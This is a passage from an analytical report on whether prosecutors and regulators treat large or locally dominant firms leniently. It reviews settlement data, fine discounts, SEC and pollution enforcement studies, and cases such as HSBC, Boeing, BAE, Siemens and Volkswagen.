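Combining these figures gives a rough settlement rate for each size of firm. About 14 firms with at least 1,000 employees were convicted and between 10 and 14 settled, so 42% to 50% of these firms avoided a conviction. Among the smallest firms, about 86 were convicted and at most four settled, a rate of 4% or less. One year's data can't give precise rates, but a tenfold difference is too large to be due to chance.

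However, courts do convict many large firms. They sentenced about 21 organisations with 1,000 or more employees in fiscal year 2025, 19% of the sentenced organisations for which the U.S. Sentencing Commission had size data. The largest cases have also moved away from settlements. Gibson Dunn identified six deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with criminal penalties of $1 billion or more between 2009 and 2020. Since 2022, all eight cases with criminal penalties and forfeiture on that scale have included a guilty plea.

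When a subsidiary of a large group pleads guilty, the parent company may still avoid conviction. Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary, pleaded guilty in 2025 to faking engine emissions tests and owed $1.6 billion in fines and forfeiture. Toyota itself was not convicted, so a count of pleas can make the treatment of a large group look harsher than it was.

### From Arthur Andersen to a single policy

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, made prosecutors wary of convicting companies. The firm had 85,000 employees and $9.3 billion in annual revenue, according to Pacific Standard's *New Database Examines How the United States Prosecutes Corporate Crime*. In 2002 the department charged it with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Clients left as soon as the charge became public,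 and after a jury convicted the firm in June, it gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury badly, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Andersen was small relative to the American economy. Even its worldwide revenue, which overstates its value added, was under 0.1% of American GDP. It was vulnerable because its business depended on trust and its clients could move to four similar firms. A company that makes aircraft or memory chips would not lose its customers so quickly.

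After the verdict, the Department of Justice revised its instructions on charging companies. The current version, *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, tells prosecutors to consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, the company's history and the value of its cooperation. It also allows them to offer a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement if a conviction would seriously harm innocent people.

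Markoff, a legal scholar, later studied convictions of listed companies from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had put a company out of business. This weakens the claim that a conviction destroys a company, but prosecutors had probably offered settlements to the companies most likely to collapse, and those companies might not have survived a conviction.

The London-based bank HSBC was the most prominent beneficiary of this caution. In December 2012 it admitted that weak controls had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. A money-laundering conviction could have led regulators to withdraw its American banking licence, and British officials had intervened on its behalf. The judge, John Gleeson, thought the agreement lenient but approved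 it in 2013 because he had little power to reject it.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC. Senior officials, including Attorney General Eric Holder, overruled them because they feared a prosecution would harm the financial system. This is the clearest American evidence that concern about collateral consequences lowered a sanction on a bank, since the prosecutors who knew the case best wanted a heavier one. But HSBC was a foreign bank, so its size relative to its home state can't explain the American decision.

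In March 2013 Holder told a congressional committee that the size of some banks made them hard to prosecute. This caused an outcry, and two months later he told another committee that no institution was beyond prosecution. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade tax, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to money laundering in 2024. Both banks kept operating after their pleas. A conviction need not close a bank, because regulators can decide not to withdraw its licence.

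Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and prosecutors accused the company of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about the software involved. In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement totaling $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

Two days before the agreement expired in January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent fraud, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because of how the monitor would be chosen. Under the new administration, prosecutors replaced the rejected deal with a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025.

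The NPA raised the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid. Boeing also promised $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for safety and compliance. It had to hire a compliance consultant but did not have to accept an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He doubted that dropping the case served the public interest but concluded he could not force the government to pursue it. Victims' relatives then asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

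Boeing fits several of the explanations for leniency. It is one of only two large makers of passenger jets, a major exporter and an important military supplier. But prosecutors also cited the risk of losing at trial, which was credible because a jury had acquitted the only individual they charged, a former Boeing test pilot, in 2022.

The department has since tried to make its decisions more predictable. In May 2025 the Criminal Division promised to decline prosecution if a company reports its own offence, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, announced in December that one policy would cover all the department's corporate criminal cases. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* dates that policy to 10 March 2026.

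A common policy could narrow the gap in treatment between small firms, which often face local prosecutors, and large ones, which more often deal with specialists in Washington. But rewards for self-reporting may widen it again. A company can report an offence only if someone inside discovers it and is willing to tell the authorities, and in a small firm the offender may be the owner.

### Discounts on fines

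A DPA spares a company a conviction and may also come with a smaller fine. *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) compares the penalty in each of 55 foreign bribery settlements since 2011 with the range that the sentencing guidelines recommend.

The case of VimpelCom, a telecommunications company that paid bribes in Uzbekistan, shows how that range is calculated. The base fine was the company's gain of $523.1 million. Every company starts with a culpability score of five points, and VimpelCom got five more because it had at least 5,000 employees and someone senior took part. It lost two for cooperating, leaving eight. For that score, the guidelines multiply the base fine by 1.6 and 3.2, so the recommended fine was between $837 million and $1.67 billion. VimpelCom's DPA set the penalty at $460.3 million, which was 45% below the bottom of the range and less than the company's gain.

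Under the guidelines, size is a reason for a heavier fine. A firm with 20 employees, the same gain and a guilty senior manager would have received one extra point instead of five, giving it a score of four and a minimum fine of $418 million, half of VimpelCom's.

In 44 of the 55 settlements, the penalty was below the bottom of the range. The average discount was 24% and the median 25%. In 16 of the 44, the penalty was lower than the base fine, although other payments, such as surrendered profits, may have brought the total above the company's gain.

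Haugh and McCartney conclude that prosecutors habitually take off about 25%, however culpable the company is. They base this partly on a statistical model in which the base fine predicted penalties very well and the culpability score did not improve the prediction. But the model is a weak test of whether culpability matters, because it adds a fixed sum for each culpability point, whereas the guidelines multiply the base fine by a number that rises with the score. Under the guidelines, one more point would have raised the minimum fine by $105 million for VimpelCom but would raise it by only $1 million for a firm with a base fine of $5 million. The model also fits small cases so badly that it predicts a negative fine for the firm with the $5 million base fine.

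The uniform discounts also have an innocent explanation in department policy, which from 2016 offered up to 25% off to bribery defendants that cooperated fully but had not reported themselves. A&O Shearman's *DOJ and Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* describes a 2026 settlement that also included a 25% reduction for cooperation and reform.

Because the study left out guilty pleas, it can't show that settling earns a bigger discount than pleading guilty. In 2025 American Express signed a non-prosecution agreement over misleading sales practices, and the software company Cadence pleaded guilty to illegal exports to China. Both received a 20% discount. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that prosecutors give the discount for cooperation, whether a company settles or pleads guilty.

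### Offences after a settlement

Companies that settled have often offended again. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a Public Citizen report (Claypool, 2019), identified 38 repeat offenders, 36 of them major corporations, which held 78 of the 535 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements made up to then. Of the 38, 24 received another agreement after their first.

Repeat offenders account for about 15% of the agreements but about 8% of the companies (38 of about 495), assuming that each of the other 457 agreements went to a different company. Most repeat offenders were large, which is unsurprising because a company with 100,000 employees and dozens of subsidiaries has more opportunities to offend than one with 50 employees.

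To judge whether convictions would have worked better, we need to know how often convicted companies reoffend. Shirley (2023) compared 127 DPAs and NPAs with 85 guilty pleas by listed American companies between 2001 and 2018. A company's yearly chance of committing a crime that the Justice Department later prosecuted fell by 14 percentage points after its first DPA or NPA, but barely changed after a guilty plea.

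Results for other misconduct were mixed. Companies with DPAs became eight percentage points less likely to face accounting cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, but seven percentage points more likely to break other regulations. Shirley found no clear extra benefit from requiring a monitor or a compliance programme.

The 14-point fall probably exaggerates the benefit of DPAs. Shirley compares each company's criminal years before and after its settlement, and the earlier years appear to include the original offence. If one company paid bribes from 2005 to 2010 and another illegally dumped waste in 2008, and neither offended again, the first would improve by six criminal years and the second by only one.

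The two groups had committed different crimes. Of 43 foreign bribery cases, 38 ended in DPAs or NPAs, whereas 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in guilty pleas. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the fall was 18 points after DPAs and 21 after pleas, a difference that chance could easily explain. The sample included only 18 guilty pleas for financial crimes, too few to rule out a real difference in either direction.

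A conviction doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In May 2025 a Credit Suisse company pleaded guilty to hiding more than $4 billion of American clients' money, after the bank had broken the terms of its 2014 plea. Prosecutors have also brought cases against Ericsson, Monsanto and NatWest (formerly Royal Bank of Scotland) for breaching their settlements.

### Whether the gap shows favour

Large firms settle far more often than small ones, but they can also offer prosecutors more. A multinational can dismiss the managers responsible, install new controls and hire lawyers to search millions of emails. The Federal Docket's *Sentencing Commission Releases Comprehensive Report on "Organizational Sentencing Guidelines"* reports that 89.6% of the 4,946 organisations sentenced over 30 years had no compliance programme. Of the 36 organisations for which courts calculated a culpability score in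 fiscal year 2025, one had an effective compliance programme, 15 cooperated and none reported its own offence.

We can't tell from these figures how much cooperation explains, because they cover only convicted organisations. A firm that reported itself would often have received a declination or a settlement, so it would not appear in the data.

The type of crime also accounts for part of the gap between large and small defendants. In Shirley's sample, which contains only listed companies, 88% of the environmental cases ended in guilty pleas, compared with 12% of the foreign bribery cases. Small firms are rarely in a position to bribe foreign officials, so a comparison of all large and small defendants partly reflects differences in the crimes involved.

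Even within Shirley's sample, companies that received DPAs were larger than those that pleaded guilty, with average assets of $74.6 billion compared with $27.6 billion. But banks hold far more assets than manufacturers with similar profits or payrolls, and 29 of the 33 cases in finance and property ended in DPAs or NPAs. The asset gap may therefore reflect how prosecutors treat banks more than how they treat large companies in general.

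Collateral consequences are harder to classify. Justice Department policy allows prosecutors to spare a company a conviction that would cost innocent people their jobs, so a prosecutor who spares a large employer for this reason is following the rules. This may not be favouritism, but the company is still treated leniently because of its size, and a company that expects such leniency has less reason to obey the law. Better controls for cooperation would not remove this effect, and a study of deterrence should not try to remove it.

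To detect favouritism that these reasons don't explain, researchers would need to match large and small firms on the offence, the gain, the seniority of those involved, earlier offences, the strength of the evidence and cooperation with investigators. They would also need data on the cases that prosecutors quietly dropped. Mergers could provide a more convincing test. If a company doubled in size through a merger between its offence and the charging decision, and prosecutors treated it more leniently than similar companies that had not grown, its new size would be the likely reason.

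All these data measure firms' absolute size. Boeing has fewer than 200,000 employees worldwide, equal to little more than 0.1% of American workers, so even the best-known settlements can't show what happens when a firm makes up a tenth of its home economy. The United States has 94 federal court districts, and a plant with 10,000 workers may dominate the economy of one district but barely affect that of another. Researchers could compare how local prosecutors treat similar offences by firms with very different shares of their district's jobs, but neither Shirley nor Haugh and McCartney did so.

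## Studies of agencies that police large local employers

Some researchers have matched the cases of accounting, pollution and safety regulators to local labour markets to measure how much a town or district depends on a firm. Heese (2014), in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, did this for the accounting cases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The argument rests on politicians' control of the SEC. The president appoints the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and Congress sets the budget. The commissioners vote on every enforcement action, so they can stop a case that their staff recommend. Enforcement can badly damage a firm. In research that Heese cites, about 34% of the firms the SEC acted against filed for bankruptcy, although some may already have been failing. If voters blame politicians for lost jobs, the SEC may be lenient with large employers even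 when they have never lobbied, much as the theory of structural power predicts.

### Fewer accounting cases for the same assets

The sample covers 11,400 non-financial companies between 1982 and 2012, or 93,207 firm-years (one firm in one year). The outcome is whether the SEC published an accounting enforcement action over the firm's accounts for that year. It did so for 694 firm-years, about 0.7% of the total, at 306 firms.

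Heese controlled for a score that estimates from a firm's finances how likely its accounts are to be wrong. Other controls included assets, profitability, age, auditor, distance from an SEC office, political donations and union membership in the industry. With these held constant, a firm with twice as many workers had about a 14% lower chance of an enforcement action, a fall from 0.74% to 0.64%. The estimate is imprecise. In four versions of the model, the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance ranged from 3% to 9%.

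The firms the SEC acted against were still larger on average, with 12,350 workers compared with 6,783 at the others. In the model, doubling a firm's assets raises its chance of an action by about 29%, which slightly more than offsets the reduction from doubling its workforce. The leniency goes to firms with many employees relative to their assets.

A second test compared firms in the top quarter by employment (roughly 4,000 workers or more) with otherwise similar smaller employers. The SEC took action in 0.5% of the large employers' firm-years and 1.3% of the others', a much bigger gap than in the main model. But only about a third of the large employers' firm-years had a close enough match, and the typical matched firm had assets of less than $400 million. The test therefore provides little evidence about giant companies, which have few counterparts with similar assets and small workforces.

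Better accounting doesn't seem to explain the gap. Large employers scored slightly worse on five of six measures of accounting quality and about the same on the sixth. The gap also appeared among firms that shareholders had sued, where there was more reason to suspect wrongdoing. In a small subsample of firms that reported where their staff worked, only American jobs were associated with fewer enforcement actions. That fits a concern for American voters, but about 90% of those firms had no foreign staff, so the comparison with foreign jobs rests on few firms.

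### Elections and committee seats

Heese tested whether large employers' advantage grew when politicians had more reason to protect jobs, which should not happen if the advantage came only from better behavior. In presidential election years, it grew for firms based in the ten most politically important states, but not across the country as a whole. Doubling the workforce in those states went with a chance of enforcement about 29% lower in election years, compared with 13% lower in other states.

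The ranking of states is crude. It divides each state's electoral votes by the winner's margin in votes, which favours small states because their margins involve fewer votes. Alaska made the top ten for 2012 even though Mitt Romney won it by 14 percentage points, and Minnesota came first for 1984 although Ronald Reagan won every other state. Such errors probably make any real effect look smaller, but they also make it harder to be sure that the gap reflects campaign strategy.

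The third finding is based on the closest measure of relative size. Heese estimated each firm's share of the workforce in the congressional district where it had its headquarters, using data from 1994 to 2008. Firms with larger shares faced fewer enforcement actions. The advantage was greater where unemployment was above the state average and the district's representative sat on a House committee that oversees the SEC or sets its budget. The table shows the change in the chance of enforcement when a firm's share rises by one percentage point, calculated from the published coefficients.

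| District unemployment | Representative not on a relevant committee | Representative on a relevant committee |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the state average | 22% lower | About the same |
| Above the state average | 11% lower | 31% lower |

The largest reduction is where political pressure should be strongest. But the second largest is in districts with low unemployment and no committee member, where there was the least motive and power to intervene, and the political explanation doesn't predict that. These estimates are also uncertain, partly because the local workforce is itself estimated from how often a company's annual report names its home state. The method assigns all the firm's workers in that state to the headquarters district, so a retailer based in Cincinnati with shops all over Ohio would look like a dominant employer in its district.

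The timing still fits pressure better than good behaviour, because a company has no obvious reason to become more honest when its representative joins a committee. But the election result has a weakness, because Heese dates each case by the year of the misstatement. If a firm falsifies its 2004 accounts, investors find out in 2006 and the SEC acts in 2009, Heese records a 2004 case. An official who wanted to protect the firm's workers during the 2004 campaign would more likely have dropped a case about 2002 accounts, so the missing cases should appear in years before the election. The paper's design assumes that fewer investigations in an election year lead the SEC to miss misstatements made that year. Firms may also change their accounting around elections, as earlier research cited in the paper suggests.

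The published version, *The Political Influence of Voters’ Interests on SEC Enforcement* (2019), adds the finding that large employers in high-unemployment states faced fewer SEC enforcement actions when a senator on an SEC oversight committee was up for election. Senators' terms end in different years in different states, so a nationwide change in SEC policy is a less likely explanation.

Politicians seem to have reason to fear SEC enforcement against local firms. Mehta and Zhao (2020), in *Politician Careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, found that members of the relevant committees were 31% more likely to lose re-election after the SEC acted against a local firm. If 6 in 100 would otherwise have lost, about 8 would lose after such an action. The scandal or a weak local economy could also have cost them votes, but a politician who blamed the SEC would have the same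 motive to intervene.

None of this evidence shows anyone intervening. Enforcement actions come at the end of a process that begins with confidential inquiries, and the SEC does not publish a list of the inquiries it drops. Commissioners might spare large employers because of political pressure, whether a politician called or they only expected a call, or because they did not want to put people out of work.

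### More questions for politically connected firms

A different division of the SEC may question a firm before its case reaches the enforcement staff. This division reviews every listed company's filings at least once every three years and sends a *comment letter* if it wants an explanation or a correction. Most letters are resolved when the firm answers the questions or changes its reports, but a few lead to an investigation.

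Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied 33,084 firm-years from 2005 to 2012. Firms that donated to politicians or lobbied received more comment letters from the SEC, the opposite of what would be expected if they could buy protection from it. Donors had a 38.5% chance of a letter in a given year, compared with 33.7% for similar firms that did not donate. The chance was 35.7% for firms that lobbied and 32.5% for similar firms that did not. The SEC also raised more issues with politically connected firms, took longer to close their reviews and involved more senior staff. Firms that lobbied the SEC itself, or were top donors to members of its oversight committees, were even more likely to receive a letter.

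These differences are barely statistically significant, and only 768 of the 4,301 donor firm-years had a suitable match. As in the study of large employers, the closest comparison leaves out most of the biggest firms.

Earlier studies had found that connected firms faced fewer enforcement actions. Heese and colleagues think the most likely reason is that SEC staff treat political activity as a warning sign and fix problems early, leaving less to punish. They also consider that politicians may influence only enforcement, since the commissioners vote on enforcement actions but not on letters. That would not by itself explain why connected firms get more letters. Both explanations could be true if staff review connected firms more closely and commissioners later spare them from enforcement.

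The comment-letter study is compatible with the findings on large employers because it concerns political money rather than jobs. A letter also carries no penalty and is unlikely to lead to layoffs, so an official who wants to protect jobs has little reason to withhold one. Heese found that large employers were about as likely as others to receive a letter, although they exchanged somewhat fewer letters with the SEC. This weakens the case for general favouritism and is consistent with officials being reluctant to impose sanctions that could harm large employers.

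### Partisanship and the choice of targets

An agency can also choose targets for partisan reasons. Miller (2023), in *Study*, describes research that found partisanship among SEC commissioners had reached a record high, mainly because more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones. This partisanship was evident in their votes and in the wording of new rules. In 2024 the attorneys general of 18 states sued the SEC for alleged partisan overreach in enforcement, according to *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*.

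Partisan votes and rules do not prove that the SEC chooses which firms to punish based on their politics. To show that, researchers would have to compare firms with similar conduct but different political ties when each party holds the majority. Heese found that the president's party made no difference to enforcement against large employers, as one would expect if both parties want to protect jobs.

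Elections can also make enforcement harsher. In *The Political Economy of Antibribery Enforcement*, Cohen and Li studied how the SEC and the Justice Department enforce American law against foreign bribery. Before a Senate election, the probability of an action against foreign firms operating in the senator's state rose by 23%, but it did not change for comparable firms headquartered in the United States.

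### Steel plants and air pollution

The best parallel to the SEC study concerns factories that really could dominate a town. In *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, Deily and Gray (1989) followed 49 steel plants from 1977 to 1986. These plants held nearly all the capacity of the traditional American steel industry. Regulators were imposing stricter air-quality standards as the industry shrank, and 21 of the plants had closed by 1987.

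Deily and Gray counted the actions that state and federal air-pollution agencies took at each plant each year, from inspections to penalties, for a total of 9,316. They also estimated how likely each plant was to close and measured its workforce as a share of county jobs. They controlled for the plant's emissions, compliance and cleanup cost, and for the general level of enforcement in its state.

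A plant with a 10% larger share of local jobs received 2.2% fewer enforcement actions. If that relationship held over a wide range, a plant with 10% of its county's jobs would receive about 40% fewer actions than one with 1%. Each rise of 10 percentage points in a plant's probability of closing was also associated with 5% fewer actions. The results were similar when Deily and Gray counted only serious actions, and their later journal article, *Enforcement of pollution regulations in a declining industry* (1991), reached the same conclusions.

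The regulators had some reason to be cautious. Plants that could expect more enforcement were more likely to close, so strictness probably eliminated jobs. It also makes little sense to force a company to install expensive filters in a plant it is about to shut. But the risk of closure cannot explain the effect of local job share, because the comparison already controls for it.

A more serious objection is that a plant may provide a large share of local jobs because its county has few people. Fewer people breathe its smoke, so a regulator trying to protect as many people as possible would focus on plants in cities. Deily and Gray controlled for emissions and for whether the area met air-quality standards, but not for population. Some of the apparent leniency could therefore be a sensible use of limited staff.

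The study found that plants in counties with high unemployment received more enforcement on average, the opposite of the predicted effect. Plants at greater risk of closure received fewer enforcement actions only where unemployment exceeded 7.2%. Regulators in those counties seem to have spared the weakest plants while pressing the stronger ones.

### Who does the enforcing

Agencies also differ in how they respond to local jobs. Deily and Gray (2007), in *Agency structure and firm culture*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety, responded differently to the risk that a steel plant would close, and linked the difference to how the two agencies are organised.

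Workplace safety allows a more direct comparison, because federal inspectors cover private employers in about half the states and state agencies cover them in the rest. Jung and Makowsky (2012), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, analysed 1.6 million inspections between 1990 and 2010. As unemployment rose, state agencies found fewer violations, including fewer serious ones, and they were more sensitive to local conditions than federal inspectors were. State officials have closer ties to local businesses and politicians, which could explain the difference. But states chose whether to run their own agencies, and those that did may differ in other ways.

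In interviews for an earlier study that Jung and Makowsky cite, OSHA officials "expressed concern about contributing to unemployment when times are bad". Yet the median initial fine was $1,625 in 1997 dollars, which would hardly close a workplace, although removing the hazard might cost far more. Jung and Makowsky report that large firms received more lenience in several respects but also paid larger fines on average. They measured company size, not share of local jobs, so their results can't show whether dominant employers were treated more leniently.

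The gap in enforcement can also arise before anyone breaks a rule. *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (Gulen and Myers, 2024) compares similar facilities on either side of borders between battleground states, where either party might win a presidential election, and other states. Facilities in battleground states were less likely to be found in violation of the Clean Water Act, partly because their permits set looser limits. *Do Battleground States Get a Break from Regulators?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) explains that permanent differences between states are a less likely cause because a state's battleground status changes over time.

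A factory that stays within a looser limit commits no violation, so enforcement records can understate how leniently a state treats its major employers. Politicians sometimes try to influence the rules themselves. Planet Detroit (2024), for example, reported that eight senators from both parties, including members from Indiana and Minnesota, had urged the EPA to reconsider proposed pollution rules for steel mills. They argued that the rules would make American steel uncompetitive and so harm national security, a concern that would apply to a steel mill regardless of how many people it employed.

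## Home prosecutors compared with foreign ones

The studies of American agencies compare how one government treats many firms. Leniency should also be visible when two governments deal with the same firm. If a home state is lenient with a company because it needs the company's jobs, exports or taxes, a prosecutor in a country that doesn't need them should punish the same offence more harshly.

A harsher foreign penalty does not prove that a home state was lenient because it depends on the firm. Suppose a company pays bribes, and its home prosecutors fine it 40 million while a foreign court fines it 150 million. If the offence deserved 100 million, the home state was too lenient and the foreign court too harsh, but if it deserved 40 million, the home state got it right. The two countries may also have different laws. A good check is to compare how they treat small firms. If the foreign court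 fines small firms almost four times as much as the home state does, dependence on the firm doesn't explain the gap.

### Fines on foreign and domestic firms

The United States offers the most data because its prosecutors pursue so many foreign companies. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials, covers any company that lists its shares on an American exchange, wherever it is based.

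Between 2001 and 2010, convicted foreign companies paid an average fine of $38 million, compared with $7.5 million for American ones, Brandon Garrett said in a University of Virginia interview (*Garrett Investigates Increase in Prosecutions of Foreign Corporate Crime*). Foreign firms made up 14% of the convictions. Garrett warned that the two groups had committed different crimes. The foreign cases mostly involved price-fixing, foreign bribery and pollution, and the foreign defendants were more often large and publicly traded. Most American organisations that courts sentence have fewer than 50 employees, so a fivefold gap in average fines is unsurprising.

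Garrett's *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* reports that foreign firms received far higher fines than comparable American ones. Woll (2022), in *Corporate Prosecutions*, repeated the analysis with 3,650 federal cases from 2000 to 2020 that ended in a conviction or a settlement. Foreign firms were defendants in 16% of the cases and paid almost 60% of the fines.

Woll found that foreign companies were 14.8 percentage points more likely than American ones to pay a fine. Among companies that paid one, a foreign company's fine was typically 6.6 times as large as that of an American company with the same type of crime, form of settlement and stock market status. The 95% confidence interval was 5.0 to 8.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

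A simpler model had put the figure at 28, but it used the logarithm of fines and so had to replace each zero with a small positive number. This makes the difference between a fine and no fine look very large. It inflated the gap because 30% of the American companies paid nothing, compared with only 12% of the foreign ones and 28% of all the companies.

Even the 6.6-fold gap in fines probably overstates any unequal treatment. Woll's data don't include revenue or assets, and indicate size only by whether a company is publicly listed. A listed American firm with $300 million in sales therefore counts as comparable to a listed multinational with $80 billion. The data also omit what each company gained from its crime, which is the starting point for fines under the sentencing guidelines. If foreign defendants gained 6.6 times as much on average, a neutral prosecutor would fine them about 6.6 times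 as much.

### Conduct, cooperation and the choice of cases

Worse behavior by foreign firms might explain the gap, but Woll doubts it because many American companies have dozens of violations on record. Woll also argues that the gap should have shrunk as foreign firms learned to respect American law, yet it grew from 7 times in Garrett's analysis to 28 times ten years later. This second argument fails because 28 is an inflated figure, which Woll's own two-step method reduced to 6.6.

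Prosecutors may also choose foreign cases differently. Investigating abroad is slow and expensive, so they have reason to pursue only the biggest offences. If they took American cases worth at least $1 million and foreign cases worth at least $10 million, the average fine would be much larger in foreign cases even if they treated every defendant alike.

To study which foreign companies prosecutors choose to pursue, researchers also need to know which ones they could have pursued but didn't. Crippa (2023) compiled a list for *Global Firms and Global Sheriffs?* from bribery cases around the world that involved non-American companies. American authorities investigated about 38% of those companies. With other characteristics held constant, a suspected company had a 33% chance of an American investigation if it had no investment in the United States and a 61% chance if it had some.

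A theory based only on dependence would predict the opposite, because foreign investors employ Americans. Crippa argues that a company with American operations cooperates because it fears for its reputation there, which gives prosecutors the documents they need. The firm depends on the American market more than the United States depends on the firm. Cohen and Li find that bribery cases against foreign firms rise before Senate elections in the states where the firms operate, which also suggests that a local presence can be a liability for a foreign company.

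American firms may be better than foreign ones at using political access to persuade officials not to open a case. This explanation is the hardest to test because neither Garrett's data nor Woll's include cases that prosecutors never brought.

### Whether the United States targets European firms

In 2019 Raphaël Gauvain, a French member of parliament, told the prime minister in an official report that American law had become a weapon in an economic war against Europe. In February 2025 President Trump paused new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), arguing that the law made American companies less competitive. Nine of the ten largest FCPA settlements involve foreign companies.

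Luskin and Vuona, in *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), tested both complaints on 82 criminal FCPA cases that the Justice Department closed between April 2016 and January 2025. Of these, 42 involved American companies and 40 involved foreign ones, and the results differed sharply.

| Outcome | Cases | Share involving foreign companies |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | 23 | 22% |
| Non-prosecution agreement | 11 | 27% |
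| Deferred prosecution agreement, with no related guilty plea | 27 | About 67% |
| Guilty plea | 21 | 71% |
| All | 82 | 49% |

Luskin and Vuona then compared companies that the department's own criteria would rank alike on the seriousness of the offence, earlier offences, and how far the company had disclosed, cooperated and reformed. They found no pattern of different treatment by nationality. The American companies had reported themselves more often, which earns a declination, and the foreign companies were more likely to have offended before. They suspect that American firms report themselves because the United States pays whistleblowers a share of the fine, so the firms expect the authorities to find out anyway.

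In individual cases, US prosecutors have been lenient with both American and foreign companies. They declined to prosecute Halliburton, an American oil services company, in 2017, although it had settled a bribery case eight years earlier. The parent companies of the Swiss firm ABB and the German firm SAP also avoided guilty pleas, despite earlier FCPA settlements and the involvement of senior managers.

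The review is better evidence than a comparison of average fines, but it relies on the department's own ratings. If prosecutors were quicker to call an American company cooperative than a foreign one that had behaved the same way, the review would miss the bias, because it would not treat the two companies as similar. Luskin and Vuona also matched cases by judgment, and there are few close matches among 82 cases.

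Under their explanation, home states can also affect how harshly foreign prosecutors treat companies. Gauvain's report proposed making it harder for French companies to hand certain information to foreign authorities and raising the penalties for doing so. A company that obeyed such a law would look uncooperative to US authorities and pay a larger penalty, so France's attempt to protect its companies would contribute to the harsh treatment it complains of.

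### The promise in Article 5

Most rich countries have promised not to protect their companies from bribery cases. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in 1999 and now has 46 parties, requires each country to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Article 5 forbids letting "considerations of national economic interest", relations with another state, or the suspect's identity influence an investigation or prosecution. A legal commentary that Luskin and Vuona quote interprets national economic interest to include the business of private companies.

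Article 5 covers only foreign bribery, so it would not have stopped American officials from sparing HSBC over money laundering, or Korean judges from citing the economy in an embezzlement case. Even in bribery cases, permitted and forbidden concerns are hard to separate. A prosecutor who weighs the harm to a company's innocent workers is applying an ordinary rule of fairness in many countries, but the loss of 10,000 jobs also hurts the national economy.

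No international court enforces the Convention. A working group of member states reviews each country's record and publishes its criticisms. By 2009, only 10 of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed a foreign bribery case.

### Siemens, BAE and Statoil

*The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* (Brewster, 2025) describes several companies that faced prosecutors both at home and in the United States. One was the German engineering group Siemens, which paid more than $805 million in bribes between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Some of its executives had budgets for bribes. German police raided its Munich headquarters and several executives' homes in 2006, and Siemens then reported itself to the American authorities. In December 2008 it pleaded guilty in the United States to falsifying its accounts, and it paid about $800 million to each country.

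Siemens was one of Germany's largest industrial employers, so German officials had the usual reasons for restraint, yet they started the case and collected as much as the Americans. The early raids are the stronger evidence that Germany was willing to discipline the company, because German police acted before Siemens had approached Washington. The equal amounts show less, since the two governments coordinated and the United States limited its own penalty to $800 million.

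In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex economic crime, dropped its investigation of BAE, the country's largest arms maker. It had been investigating some $2 billion in suspected corrupt payments to Saudi officials over a contract for Tornado aircraft. Tony Blair's government had warned that Saudi Arabia might stop sharing intelligence, but many observers suspected that exports and jobs were the real reason. Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. The SFO's director had said he would have made the same choice even if Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbade it, because he believed lives were at risk.

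The United States then opened its own investigation, and the SFO started a new one into payments in Tanzania. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to charges including false statements about its anti-bribery programme and paid $400 million. In Britain it admitted an accounting offence and paid about $50 million, nearly all of it for the people of Tanzania rather than as a fine.

The American penalty was eight times the British one, but the two pleas covered different conduct, so the ratio doesn't measure British leniency. The end of the Saudi inquiry is much clearer evidence of it. The British government stepped in to protect an important firm, while the United States, which had less at stake, went ahead and obtained a guilty plea. Britain's official reason for ending its inquiry was security rather than employment, which fits the national-champion explanation at least as well as concern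 for jobs.

The difference was smaller for Statoil, an oil company controlled by the Norwegian state. Norway fined it $3 million for bribery in Iran. The U.S. Justice Department refused to treat the matter as closed and made Statoil pay another $10.5 million.

### Volkswagen in two countries

The Volkswagen case comes closer to a controlled comparison because both countries punished the same deception. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. About 590,000 of these cars were in the United States, out of some 10.7 million worldwide.

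Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, or about $4,700 for each affected car there. In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig, near the company's headquarters, fined the company €1 billion, or about €93 for each affected car worldwide. The Braunschweig prosecutors work for the state of Lower Saxony, which holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes and received the money.

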